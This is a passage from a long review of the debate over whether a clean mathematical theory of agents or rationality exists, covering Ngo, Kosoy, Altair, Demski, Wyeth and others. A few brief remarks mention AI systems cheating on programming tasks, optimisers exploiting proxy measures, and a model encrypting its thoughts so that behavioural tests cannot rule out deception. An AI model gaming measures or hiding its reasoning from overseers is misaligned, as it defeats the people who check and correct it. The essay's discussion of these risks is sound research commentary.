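He doesn't claim that anyone could work out the theory from nothing. He doubts Archimedes could have found much of computability theory, because nothing in Archimedes' life pointed towards a computing machine. But he thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have found it without first inventing the transistor, if they had believed the world depended on it. In his view, researchers today have as much experience of agents as Turing had of computation in 1936. He also rules out experiments on very powerful agents, because none existed when he wrote and he considers them too dangerous to build just for a test.

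The argument depends most on its premise about known laws, which is also the easiest premise to doubt. Meteorologists know the equations that govern moving air, but they still need thousands of weather stations because the outcome depends on the starting conditions. For a language model, the starting conditions include an enormous body of human writing, which nobody could deduce by reasoning alone. Altair's premise is more plausible for questions about all possible learners than for questions about the ones companies train. His comparison to conjectures is also weak, because axioms settle a conjecture only after somebody has fixed the definitions, and Altair says the field is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones.

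One sympathetic reader, Mateusz Bagiński, thought the theory of agents might turn out like the theory of computation, or equally like the study of complex systems, in which researchers prove some results and have to observe or simulate the rest. He mentioned Kleiber's law, which says that an animal's energy use grows roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses about 1,000 times as much. Max Kleiber found the pattern in the 1930s by measuring animals. Decades later, Geoffrey West and his colleagues derived the exponent from the geometry of the branching networks that carry supplies through a body. Their mathematics was general, but they knew which exponent to derive because Kleiber had already measured it.

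### Clean and messy sciences

Vanessa Kosoy reached a similar conclusion through a different argument, first in a debate with Ngo under his 2018 essay and then in a review that restated Kosoy's side. The review ranks the sciences from clean to messy. Mathematics and fundamental physics are the cleanest, with exact concepts and short theories, followed by the physics of materials, biology, psychology and finally economics.

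Kosoy attributes the mess to looking at a particular case. A theory of something particular has to include the information that distinguishes it from everything else, so a general theory of planets can be simpler than a full description of the Earth. Similarly, a fairly simple theory might describe what shapes continents can have and which are likely, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Kosoy sees a human brain as like Africa, one arbitrary case full of evolutionary accidents. A theory of intelligence would cover all possible minds, so it could be much simpler than a description of any one of them.

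In this picture, the study of intelligence is a tower beside the tower of physics. The ground floor holds the abstract theory of rationality, including AIXI and the computational limits that do not depend on the type of machine. One such limit is polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*. A limit of *n*³ steps does depend on the type of machine, so it belongs on a higher floor, and a limit of 245*n*³ steps belongs higher still. Mathematics is useful on every floor, but the upper floors contain more numbers that have to be measured.

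Kosoy also argued that rationality should be simple because it is in some sense more fundamental than physics, since people use it to find the correct physics. Ngo replied that people can use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, although mathematics is far more complex than the game. This is a good reply, because a tool for understanding simple things need not be simple. It does not refute the argument from zooming in, but that argument has its own gap, which is that a broad subject may have a simple theory only because there is little to say about it. For example, "objects heavier than a kilogram" is a very short description that covers a great many things, and almost nothing interesting is true of all of them. Kosoy therefore needs evidence that agents have more in common than heavy objects do, and looks for it in two fields that already have general theories of messy things.

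The first is evolution. Ngo had used biological fitness as his example of a real quantity that no simple equation captures. Kosoy answered that fitness is just the expected number of descendants, which is precise enough under normal conditions, and that biologists routinely study it with mathematical models. In 1927, J. B. S. Haldane calculated that if carriers of a new gene variant have 1% more offspring than average, the variant has about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population instead of dying out. Under his assumptions, the result holds for beetles and oaks alike. But biologists have to count offspring to find the 1%, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings, and no theory predicts it. The example shows that a process can have a simple theory even when the facts about each case are very complicated, but that the theory may not answer a question about a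 particular organism or a particular AI.

Learning theory, the other field, is closer to the study of agents. Suppose a learner has a list of *N* possible rules, one of which is true, and chooses any rule that agrees with *m* randomly drawn examples. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^*m* of agreeing with them all, which is less than *e*^(−ε*m*). There are fewer than *N* such rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with every example is below *N* *e*^(−ε*m*). With a million rules, 1,843 examples are enough to be 99% sure that the chosen rule is wrong at most 1% of the time. This bound holds whatever the rules are about and whatever the learner is made of.

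Deep learning does not yet fit into this theory. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy said that learning captures most of what people mean by thinking, and that recent AI strongly supports this view, but that nobody has a good mathematical account of why deep learning works. It is provable that one neural network sometimes cannot feasibly learn what another does, yet networks often succeed on real problems. Kosoy's explanation is that the real world has some special property that makes it learnable, but nobody has managed to describe that property. This complicates the case for discovering the theory by reasoning alone. If learners succeed because of a peculiarity of our universe, part of the theory may be mundane mathematics in the sense of *Finding pi and G in Mathland*.

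Another commenter objected to Kosoy that algorithms do not get simpler as they get better. The ordinary way to multiply two square tables of numbers with *n* rows takes about *n*³ steps. A more complicated method takes about *n*^2.8, and a much more complicated one about *n*^2.4. If intelligence is similar, the best minds may be very long collections of tricks. Kosoy saw two likely outcomes for multiplication. Either there is a best possible exponent, with a method simple enough for people to understand, or there is an endless series of better and more complicated methods, which people can prove has no simple end. Kosoy would count either outcome as understanding the subject. That is fair, but in the second case researchers would know how ability depends on complexity and still be unable to understand the most capable system they had.

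The review ends with the question of which floors matter for safety. An aircraft designer can ignore particle physics, but needs chemistry if the fuel might explode and electromagnetism if lightning might strike. Kosoy traces the danger of AI to Goodhart's curse: when a system strongly optimises a measure that only roughly matches what people want, it tends to find cases where the measure differs from what they want. Since this can happen to any optimiser, Kosoy concludes that safety requires the ground floor. John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* also bases its defence of foundational work on optimisation pressure.

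### Evidence from brains and machines

Before deep learning took over the field, *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) weighed evidence for and against the view that intelligence is largely intelligible. In the paper's terms, intelligence is intelligible to the extent that efficient algorithms for it follow from simple general principles, as in physics. The AI pioneer John McCarthy leaned towards this view when he guessed that human-level AI might take 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells and 5 Faradays, followed by 0.3 Manhattan Projects. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby took the opposite view, comparing the mind to a Swiss army knife, with separate tools that evolved for separate jobs.

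Some mathematical results support McCarthy's view. A program for Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that would need unlimited computing power, fits easily into 100 lines of Python. Hutter also found a method that solves any problem in a well-defined class in at most about five times the best provable time limit for that class, plus a fixed delay that is far too long for practical use. Salamon and colleagues say such results leave open whether any method is general, simple and fast enough to run.

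The "no free lunch" theorems count against McCarthy. Averaged over all logically possible worlds, every learning algorithm does equally well, because for each world in which the sun keeps rising there is another in which it stops tomorrow. One learner can beat another only if its guesses suit the world it is in. Salamon and colleagues infer that a general intelligence is possible only where many different tasks share some regularity. They also use Manuel Blum's work on the limits of speeding up computations to suggest that the quickest way to predict the result of some physical processes may be to let them run. That would limit every mind, but it would hardly show that minds have no theory, since the best-known theorem about computers is also about something they cannot do.

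The biological evidence is mixed too. If intelligence is intelligible, evolution might produce a cleverer animal just by adding more of the same brain tissue, whereas if it is a collection of special tricks, every gain needs a new trick. Brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in the octopus family, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it evolves fairly easily. But people are very good at ancient tasks such as seeing and finding their way, and poor at long mental arithmetic. Salamon and colleagues take this as a sign that particular abilities evolve more easily than general ones, though many particular abilities together can approximate a general one.

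They found the same mixture in culture, where the scientific method made communities more capable but so did potato farming and Arabic numerals. They concluded that the evidence "weakly" favours intelligibility, and called it extremely preliminary.

Developments since 2010 have made Salamon and colleagues' test harder to interpret. They expected that, if intelligence was not very intelligible, AI would improve gradually through systems whose workings nobody understood. That describes the rise of language models quite well. But developers got much of the improvement by making networks of similar design larger, and Salamon and colleagues had counted the success of that strategy in brains as evidence for intelligibility. Both observations make sense if a simple training procedure produces complex systems.

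*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence can be understood. Its main evidence that intelligence has regularities is that much the same genes built the brains that chipped handaxes and the brains that designed nuclear reactors, without people first evolving an organ for designing reactors. It also points to existing knowledge, such as exact accounts of what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, and to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers understood every part of it. The supplement grants that there may be no short description of how ChatGPT works, but people learned what fire is even though nobody can predict which ember will fly off a burning log.

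The comparison with fire is a good reply to the claim that messy examples rule out a general theory. It gives much less support to Altair's approach, because chemists explained fire by burning things in closed vessels and weighing the results. Salamon and colleagues likewise looked for their answer in rats and crows. A theory can be short and still be discoverable only through observation, as Maxwell's equations were. So this evidence, if it holds up, supports the existence of a simple theory more than it supports Altair's way of looking for one.

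### The comparison with computation

Altair's case relies heavily on Turing. Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two readers, gjm and dsj, pointed out that Turing was trying to solve Hilbert's decision problem, and that his practical work came later. Altair replied that he had not been very confident of the claim and welcomed the correction.

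The mistake matters for two reasons. First, although Turing needed no experiments, he had a precise question to answer, and could judge a definition of "procedure" partly by whether it settled that question. Agent foundations has no single question of that kind. Second, Turing's work is not an example of someone setting out to find the theory behind a future technology and succeeding, which is what Altair hopes to do.

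The longest criticism on LessWrong came from an anonymous commenter outside AI safety, who argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did, and that computation may be an exception. The critic quoted the AI researcher Conor Leahy, who had said that different approaches to computation turned out to be deeply equivalent, but that with ideas such as consciousness there may be nothing so definite to find. Comparing agency to computation therefore assumes what Altair needs to show.

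That objection refutes any argument of the form "it worked for Turing, so it will work for us". It does not show that agency is unlike computation, and the critic gave no figure for how often attempts to formalise an important concept succeed.

Another commenter, aysja, replied with a list of successes that began in thought: Einstein's work on relativity, Leo Szilard's analysis of an imaginary demon that sorts molecules, information theory, Turing machines, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". Aysja added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a low success rate may be acceptable when the successes are so valuable. This rebuts the critic's claim that approaches without constant feedback from observation almost always fail, but it doesn't show how likely a theory of agents is to succeed, because the list includes only successes.

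The critic answered that these theories succeeded only because scientists then tested them and threw out the ones that failed. That is true of part of the list. Astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the eclipse of 1919, and scientists needed X-ray images and chemical analysis to find Schrödinger's crystal in DNA. In 2012 physicists used a single bead in a laser trap to confirm a relative of Szilard's idea, Rolf Landauer's minimum heat for erasing one bit of information. But no experiment corrected Turing's definition of a machine or Shannon's formula for information. Engineers had to check only whether real devices and telephone lines were close enough to the mathematics. The list divides between mundane and Schelling mathematics, so each commenter was right about part of it. Whether testing has to shape a theory of agents or only its applications depends on which kind of theory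 it is, so the history cannot settle the question.

The critic had a stronger point in asking how Altair's theory would apply to agents that already exist. People and current AI models behave like agents in some ways and not in others. Researchers can't use a theorem to determine how closely a given system fits the definition, so they would have to observe systems to find out where even a canonical theory applies. Altair replied that he had meant something narrower by "experiments", such as running machine-learning code, and that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. After a little over three years he had no theory to test, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years.

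Altair's position in the comments is more moderate than in his essay, which says that existing models do not display what he wants to understand. When Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, as a field whose researchers put it beyond the reach of experiment, Altair replied that he wanted a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Cole Wyeth of AIXI Labs offered Showell an example. Wyeth had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting sequences drawn from a universal prior, without any further training for the task, and reported that they apparently are. He called the connection very loose, but the prediction could have failed.

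Ngo also commented on the essay, writing that he had changed his mind dramatically over the past few years and now held something very close to the realism he had once criticised. He added that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He gave little argument for this in the thread, and the arguments against realism he published in 2018 still need an answer.

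## The case that a theory of agents must come from observation

Judging from history, Ngo was fairly optimistic in 2018 about describing things mathematically. He was less optimistic about describing intelligent thought this way, whereas a realist would be more optimistic. He now works on a theory of agency himself, though other sceptics still rely on the reasons he gave then.

### Momentum and fitness

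Ngo compared three properties used to describe and predict things: momentum, evolutionary fitness and intelligence. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. If a one-tonne car moving at 20 metres per second hits a stationary one-tonne car and the two lock together, they move off at 10 metres per second, whatever their make. Biologists need the idea of fitness just as much, but they can't write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo thought no such equation exists, because it would have to describe more or less the whole organism, its genes and its surroundings. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects a person against severe malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease, and even one copy brings no advantage where there is no malaria.

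Kosoy defines fitness as the expected number of descendants, but biologists still have to count the descendants. An AI developer with a perfect definition of intelligence might likewise still have to measure it.

Realists about rationality expect intelligence to resemble momentum. Ngo listed nine wide-ranging ideas that this mindset makes seem natural.

The broadest claim is that some simple yet powerful framework describes intelligence. Ngo did not accept AIXI as an example, for the same reason that he would not call physics a simple yet powerful description of biology. The laws of physics may determine everything a frog does, but studying those laws teaches us little about frogs.

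Realists also tend to think that a given body of evidence justifies one particular degree of belief, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. Suppose somebody has a minute to estimate the probability that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. About one in 46 numbers of that size is prime, which suggests 2%. But 67 is itself prime, and of the 18 smaller prime exponents, 9 give a prime number, which suggests 50%. A realist expects there to be a right answer for a one-minute reasoner. Ngo saw no reason to assume so. (The number is not prime, but finding that out by hand takes much longer than a minute.)

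In 1976 Robert Aumann proved the agreement theorem, which states that two people who start with the same probabilities cannot end up with different ones for a claim if each person's probability is common knowledge between them, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Realists find it natural to apply this to human arguments. One commenter thought that wildly implausible, because two people trying to reach agreement by exchanging probabilities would each need to know exactly what the other might have observed, and one slip would ruin the process, so they would do better to tell each other what they know.

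The last of the four is about contradictory preferences. Somebody who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap and keep swapping forever. Realists think such preferences are bad even in a person who is very good at spotting and refusing these trades.

That idea came up in the conversation that led Ngo to write the essay. Ngo said that evolution gave people a jumble of moral intuitions, so some contradictions among them were acceptable. A friend answered that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime and accepting it as an axiom. The friend also thought that the contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if his brain were made orders of magnitude larger. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent might still be an odd assembly of modules, only roughly describable as having beliefs, and that there might be "no canonical way" to scale him up.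 One engineer might improve his memory and another might speed up his deliberation, and the two resulting minds might want different things. Nothing in the original Ngo would settle which was the true enlargement. Turing's and Church's different definitions of computability turned out to cover the same functions, but different ways of scaling up a mind might never produce the same agent.

Ngo also asked what happens when people apply their everyday model of one another, as consistent agents with beliefs and goals, to much more intelligent beings. It could be like using Newton's physics where relativity applies. Newton's formula for momentum is off by only about 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light. Or it could be like cave dwellers reasoning about outer space from the stones they throw, which all slow down and fall. Both models work well in familiar conditions, so nobody can tell from the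 everyday model's success with humans which of the two it resembles.

### A default and not a proof

Ngo's main evidence was that human and animal intelligence is messy, and so are neural networks, the closest replica of it so far. He conceded that people can do tasks they did not evolve to do, which favours realism. But animals also thrive in new environments, as rabbits did in Australia, and that does not make fitness any easier to define mathematically.

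Even Nate Soares of MIRI, whom the anonymous critic of Altair's essay on LessWrong quoted, expects the first minds that humanity makes to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. Soares adds that such a mind would resolve its internal conflicts over time. A realist could therefore say that the theory describes what the mind eventually becomes, but people would first have to live through the period before that.

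None of this proves that a theory of agents is impossible, and Ngo didn't claim it did. He said he was explaining his position more than justifying it, and was not calling all nine ideas false. In the comments he described his view as default scepticism, arguing that most things cannot be formalised and asking why intelligence should be an exception. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* complains that critics of the field have never got beyond such scepticism. It says they find the field's goal far-fetched, fail to get closer to it and give up, without showing that the task is impossible or even very unlikely to succeed.

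A default of this kind is reasonable, but it is weak evidence. How often formalisation succeeds depends on what one counts as an attempt, and logicians in 1930 could have wrongly doubted, on the same grounds, that the idea of a procedure could be formalised. The default puts the burden of proof on the realists, who could meet much of it with a single good theorem about real agents.

### How a thing works and what it is

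After Demski complained that the word "realism" was unclear, Ngo distinguished understanding how something functions from understanding its nature, which he had conflated. In 1827, Georg Ohm published his law that the current in a circuit equals voltage divided by resistance, so a 12-volt battery drives 2 amps through 6 ohms. J. J. Thomson identified the electron seventy years later. Engineers built telegraphs and power stations in the meantime, but they needed to know about electrons to understand cases that volts and ohms alone didn't explain. Ngo accepted that, in the long run, understanding really well how a thing functions requires understanding its nature.

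This brought him closer to MIRI than his essay had suggested. He had thought its researchers wanted to know how intelligence functions, but now saw that they first wanted to know what it is. He still disagreed with their method. He thought work on AIXI and decision theory examines what happens as intelligence increases without limit, much as Einstein imagined what happens as speed approaches that of light. He doubted that anyone could have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that live arbitrarily long or have arbitrarily many young. Thomas Malthus perhaps did something similar when he considered long-term population growth, but the decisive insights arguably came from specific observations of plants and animals. Ngo also thought that "perfect fitness" made no sense, even given the theory of evolution. Biologists do have a concept of an organism that breeds from birth, has endless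 offspring and never dies, called a Darwinian demon, but they use it mostly to explain why real organisms have to give up one advantage to gain another.

He therefore proposed splitting the original claim in two. The first claim is that intelligence is intelligible, which depends on how lawlike the best account of how it works turns out to be. The second is realism about rationality, which depends on whether perfect rationality is well defined under the best theory anyone will ever have. In a note added to the essay in 2020, he put the core disagreement more practically, as how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems whose behaviour worries us.

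The 2020 version is the best of the three because it allows that the limit may exist and still be of little use. Steam engines show how a limit can be useful for some questions and not others. In 1824 Sadi Carnot analysed an ideal engine, which would have to run infinitely slowly. His analysis implies that no real engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn more than half of the heat it takes in into work. But it doesn't help predict which boiler will burst, and people worried about early AGI may be asking a question more like that one.

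*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate that followed Ngo's essay, takes another version of the disagreement from a comment by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. The question is whether theories of rationality will ever be precise enough to build on through several levels. A Python programmer relies on an interpreter, which runs on machine code, which runs on logic gates made of transistors, and each level is so exact that the programmer can ignore the ones below. An imprecise theory can't support levels like this because its errors compound. If each step of an argument holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 50 steps holds about 8% of the time. So if the theory of agents turns out as loose as the theory of evolution, and a trained AI system lies two or more levels above it, the theory will not help anyone build the system. Both conditions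 are guesses about the future, but they are more definite than the question of whether intelligence resembles momentum.

### Planets and strings

Believers in a simple theory like to appeal to astronomy. The critic on LessWrong quoted an older exchange in which a commenter called Villiam imagined two groups trying, centuries ago, to find out how the planets move. Group A is sure that the planets follow a simple rule, assumes that the orbits are circles, and sets out to measure their diameters. Group B thinks nature is too complicated for such rules. Villiam argued that group A's successors would eventually succeed, even though they would have to add epicycles (small circles riding on larger ones) and later abandon circles altogether. He thought group B lacked the energy to make progress.

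Ngo accepted Villiam's example of the planets but disagreed with the lesson he drew from it. Planetary motion is easy to formalise, and astronomers could only observe it, not experiment on it. Ngo asked Villiam to imagine the same argument among sociologists studying what makes people happy, or investors studying what makes new companies succeed. In those fields, group B makes progress by trying things, as inventors and entrepreneurs do, while group A may spend years on increasingly elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications. Ngo said that turning to physics for comparisons when thinking about intelligence was a very good example of realism about rationality.

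Even the history of astronomy supports group B more than Villiam allowed. Babylonian astronomers predicted possible eclipses from written records, using a cycle of 223 lunar months, without any geometrical model of the heavens. Johannes Kepler, who firmly believed in simple laws, gave up circular orbits because his best circular model for Mars disagreed with Tycho Brahe's measurements by 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the Moon. Group A was right that a simple law existed, but they could find out which one only through observation.

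Showell compares agent foundations to string theory, adapting a criticism of string theory by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder. String theory's characteristic effects appear at energies around a million billion times those of the largest particle collider. Showell argues that agent foundations has likewise chosen a subject nobody can test, idealised superintelligence, and that its main use of people and existing AI systems is to overfit its models to them. Early computer scientists also began without the machines they were theorising about, but they could expect to have computers one day.

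Altair answered that he was aiming for testable predictions about present systems. Showell replied on LessWrong that the comparison was about the field's method, not its goal, and asked to see any predictions the field had produced. Altair then rejected the description of the method too, saying that most of the work of Garrabrant, Demski, Wentworth and others does not proceed by reasoning about ideal superintelligences.

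The comparison with string theory fails because theorists of agents have no such excuse for not running experiments, which should worry them more than if the comparison had held. Nobody can build the collider that string theorists need, but agents of a sort are everywhere, and anyone can run experiments on a language model for a few dollars. The anonymous critic also made this point and added that scientists often study things that do not exist yet, such as room-temperature superconductors, by experimenting on the materials they have.

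### Metaphors turned into mathematics

*Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* was posted in June 2026 by someone who had begun research in the field during the previous year and had studied French thought at college. It compares the field to the work of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. Freud's ideas about the unconscious pushed people in a useful direction, though later experiments failed to support many of his specific claims. Lacan built on Freud with graphs and algebraic symbols, and published the result in 1966, nearly a decade after cognitive science began its rise. His notation can be as enjoyable to work through as a hard puzzle, but the post argues that theories built on theories become "castles in the sky" with little power to predict anything.

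The post's main example from AI safety is Andrew Critch's work on boundaries. Critch starts from cases such as an employee who does or doesn't keep work out of private life, and suggests that the same notion matters for many kinds of agents. He later formalises it with an approximate version of a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the influence between a thing's inside and its outside. If a cell's membrane were a perfect blanket, somebody who knew its exact state would learn nothing more about the interior by examining the fluid around the cell. The post favours the informal idea but doubts the mathematics, which seems to give false precision to something inherently approximate. It is more critical of the "sharp left turn", the prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. Several accounts of how AI goes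 wrong depend on this prediction, which the post calls poorly specified.

One reader saw a tension in the post, which accuses the field of both too little rigour and too much formalism. Another thought the charge of vagueness was unfair to the field's better writers, such as Christiano and Kosoy. The author accepted that the examples could be better and explained that the post was not an attack on agent foundations as such. Theorists should state their assumptions openly, ideally as axioms, so that others can judge them, rather than start from metaphors as Lacan did.

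The most forceful reply was that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that does not exist. On this view, empirical researchers study the systems they can observe, when people need a way to understand systems they cannot yet observe. Other readers answered that the path people take to superintelligence will probably shape what they get, so today's systems are evidence about it. One of them distrusted any claim about all possible minds. Defenders of the first view responded that an AI may one day invent kinds of AI unlike those people know how to build. That is possible, but it also makes it harder to know which theorems will apply.

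A reader who had once given a talk on agent foundations at a university in Tokyo made a different kind of criticism. On the last slide, the speaker noted that the field had been developing mathematics for any agent since 2014, and that machines able at least to simulate agency had existed since 2022. The speaker asked why nobody had checked whether Gemini updates its beliefs as Kosoy's version of Bayesian learning prescribes, or whether ChatGPT's internal computations follow one of the field's decision theories. The speaker knew of a few papers in that direction, but most of them only asked models how they would choose in some puzzle, which requires no theory of agency. Checking the theories against existing models is a fairer test than asking theorists to predict superintelligence, and it is one they could pass. If the mathematics failed to apply, the speaker thought that finding out why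 would also be exciting. Wyeth's prediction about language models and the universal prior is a small step toward such a test.

### Build, measure, formalise locally

Sceptics of a general theory still have a use for mathematics. Ngo mentioned the wiring of nerves, where graph theory could probably show which layouts are best, while biologists continue to study actual animals closely. Jim Manzi gives governments similar advice in his book *Uncontrolled*, which a commenter called jamii brought into the debate on LessWrong. Manzi argues that physicists can generalise from a few small experiments to a universal law, but that researchers in psychology or economics should run many experiments in real settings and expect many partial theories, each useful in its own local setting.

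For AI, that means building a system, measuring what it does and fitting a theory over the range measured. A researcher might record how often a model cheats on programming tasks of increasing difficulty, fit a curve to the results, and check whether it holds for the next model. If it doesn't, the researcher learns where to look next. Nobody has to settle what an agent is before starting. Developers can still understand what they build this way. Another commenter pointed out that a full account of how birds fly would be incredibly complex, yet engineers built aircraft that are simpler and faster than any bird.

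Local theories can fail just outside the range of conditions in which they were tested. The filament of an old-fashioned light bulb has roughly ten times as much resistance when it glows as when it is cold, so somebody who measured it with a weak battery and applied Ohm's law would overestimate the current from the mains about tenfold. This mistake is harmless because one can measure the bulb again, but there may be no chance to measure again after a similar mistake about an AI system that is much more capable than the last.

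The obvious remedy is to take small steps. In the comments on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, its author imagined a treaty that froze AI at its current level and allowed the next model only when people were sure that it was aligned. The author suspected that showing this for one model would be much easier than solving alignment for all possible models. A reader replied that it would be almost as hard, since a model might encrypt its thoughts and no test of behaviour can definitely rule out deception. This is a serious objection to relying on measurement alone, but it also applies to theorists, who have to check whether a given network meets their theorem's conditions.

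## The case for foundational work without one true theory

Altair and his critics mostly assume that the value of agent foundations depends on whether a clean theory of agents exists. Some agent foundations researchers disagree. In a comment on Ngo's 2018 essay, one wrote that their view of the work did not depend on realism about rationality. This researcher did not believe in a true rationality "out there in the world", a true decision theory, or even a true notion of intelligence. They worked on the subject because something still confused them after they had given up those ideas, and because AI safety seemed fairly hopeless while people remained so confused about whatever these words describe.

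The five-and-ten problem shows that someone can doubt that there is one correct decision theory and still be confused about how an agent should reason. They can still see that a program should not reason its way into taking $5 when it could take $10, and still want to know which step of its reasoning to reject.

### Demski's review

Demski argued for this position at length in a later review of Ngo's essay. He called the supposed crux a straw man, said it wasn't his own, and thought that people who considered it theirs were probably mistaken. Asked to choose between momentum and fitness, he put himself and most of MIRI's circle nearer to fitness. He added that little depended on the choice, because biologists find fitness very important without caring much how real it is. He compared MIRI to someone who points out the similarities between animals and tells biologists they should want to invent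 the theory of evolution, and the critics to people who reply that biologists don't need such a theory.

Demski pointed out that population genetics is highly mathematical even though its models are false in detail. The models tend to assume, for example, that generations never overlap and that a population mixes perfectly when it breeds. Biologists have still built further theories, such as kin selection, on the concept of fitness. In W. D. Hamilton's 1964 version, a gene for helping relatives spreads when *rb* > *c*. Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is ½, so the gene spreads only if the sibling gains more than two offspring for each one the helper loses.

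Some people do defend the straw man. Daniel Filan, an AI researcher who had interned at MIRI, expected a theory of bounded rationality about as neat as electromagnetism, and said he would be less interested in AIXI if he didn't. The alternative he had in mind was that theories of rationality are only about as precise as explanations of why the Industrial Revolution began in England. Demski thought this alternative was wrong, but agreed that it would make a big difference if it were right. So Demski's case depends on the subject being mathematical enough for something like population genetics, though it doesn't need a concept as precise as momentum.

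Demski's argument also depends on alignment being very hard without theory. He thought developers might make AI capable "blindly", with enough computing power and tricks, but that nobody could align such a system with high confidence without understanding it better. He took his model of confidence from computer security, where a good argument rests on a few assumptions that are each very likely, and does not require an exact model of the attacker. Rohin Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system that people actually build. Both men doubted that a theory would arrive in time to affect real systems, but Demski was so pessimistic about the alternatives that he worked as though it would. That bet is reasonable given his pessimism, but it gives people who share Christiano's hopes for prosaic methods no reason to switch to foundational work.

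Demski and Ngo ended closer to agreement than they began. Ngo now complained that MIRI mostly studied intelligence in the limit, where the concept might make no sense. Demski partly agreed, since he was then trying to take the idea of agency apart himself, and he allowed that the field might emphasize the limit too much. But he said the field had inherited perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to make it more realistic. His example was logical induction, a method by Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It describes how a reasoner improves over time, whereas the classical account describes a reasoner that is already perfect. However, logical induction still needs a massive amount of computing power.

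Ngo doubted that anyone would get far by starting from an incoherent ideal and cutting it down. Demski answered that expected value began as a rule for gamblers and has been useful ever since. This example supports starting from the ideal in games where someone can list the outcomes in advance. Embedded agents can't list the outcomes in advance, so it is less clear that they are a case where the ideal is a good starting point.

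### Whether "confused" is the right word

Cole Wyeth of AIXI Labs has questioned the confusion argument from inside the field. In *We are confused about agency* (2026), he calls the phrase a sign of membership in the culture around MIRI and says people usually offer it as a reason to delay AI until mathematicians have finished certain research. He is about 65% confident that the phrase is wrong. He takes "confused" to mean lacking even the right concepts, and he thinks statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already supply most of them. He doesn't expect a very clean theory of bounded agents, and he compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles, some widely shared machinery such as DNA, some hard limits from thermodynamics, and many particular mechanisms.

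Wyeth still wants foundational research, but on narrower questions. He thinks people are confused about what it means for one system to reliably accept correction from another, and about whether a powerful learner could store its knowledge in a form people can read.

Ngo objected that Wyeth had misunderstood the slogan, which in Ngo's view means that the present paradigm, expected-utility maximisation, has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better one remains to be found. Ngo drew a comparison with physicists before Einstein, who could have pointed to many successful equations about space and time but would have been wrong to conclude that they understood either. Wyeth replied that expected utility works quite well for ideal agents, and that its failures elsewhere might call for several different models instead of one replacement. Another commenter argued that a theory of bounded agents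 should become the theory of unbounded ones as the bound grows. Wyeth answered, correctly, that this is a condition a clean theory would have to meet and doesn't show that such a theory exists.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on alignment, turned the comparison with life against Wyeth. He argued that biologists before Darwin also had plenty of useful knowledge, and that once Linnaeus had classified the species, they might have thought they had the concepts they needed. A biologist in 1900 might have thought the same while knowing nothing of the networks in which genes switch one another on and off. Wyeth answered that the period of deep ignorance was short, because Lamarck had a partly correct account of adaptation and was Darwin's contemporary. But Lamarck published his theory in 1809, the year Darwin was born and fifty years before *On the Origin of Species*, so the dates give this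 answer little support. To his credit, Wyeth asked whether his own standard would have led him to mistake Lamarck's theory for a well-developed one, and wasn't sure.

They also disagreed about what to study. Wyeth thinks researchers need to understand trust, so studying what a mind is would be a mistake. Benson-Tilsen answers that a mind able to rewrite itself may discard the very part researchers have understood, so they need a theory of minds to know which parts will last. This is a better argument for general theory than the slogan, at least for AI that rewrites itself. Wyeth replies that designers need to understand only the agent they choose to build. Similarly, programmers can write programs that they can verify, even though nobody can verify an arbitrary program.

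### Agency as a way of modelling

Wyeth regards agents as a cluster of similar things with no sharp boundary. When a commenter gave him a list of about twenty things and asked which were agents, he accepted a dog, the company Amazon and a rocket that steers itself, and rejected evolution by natural selection. He said it is only sometimes useful to think of the United Kingdom as an agent.

Jonas Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, develops this attitude into a general account. The phrase "intentional stance" comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used it for the strategy of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, nobody could predict a chess program's next move by following its transistors, but anyone who assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win can predict that it will recapture a queen.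 Hallgren describes such an assumption as compression, because a short description replaces a very long one. The best description is then the one that predicts best for its length, and it can vary with what somebody wants to predict.

His main example is a slime mould, a single cell without a nervous system that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. A control theorist describes it as a network of feedback loops. If ρᵢ is the amount of living material in tube *i* and ρᵢ* is the amount the tube tends towards, then

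dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ), summed over the neighbouring tubes *j*.

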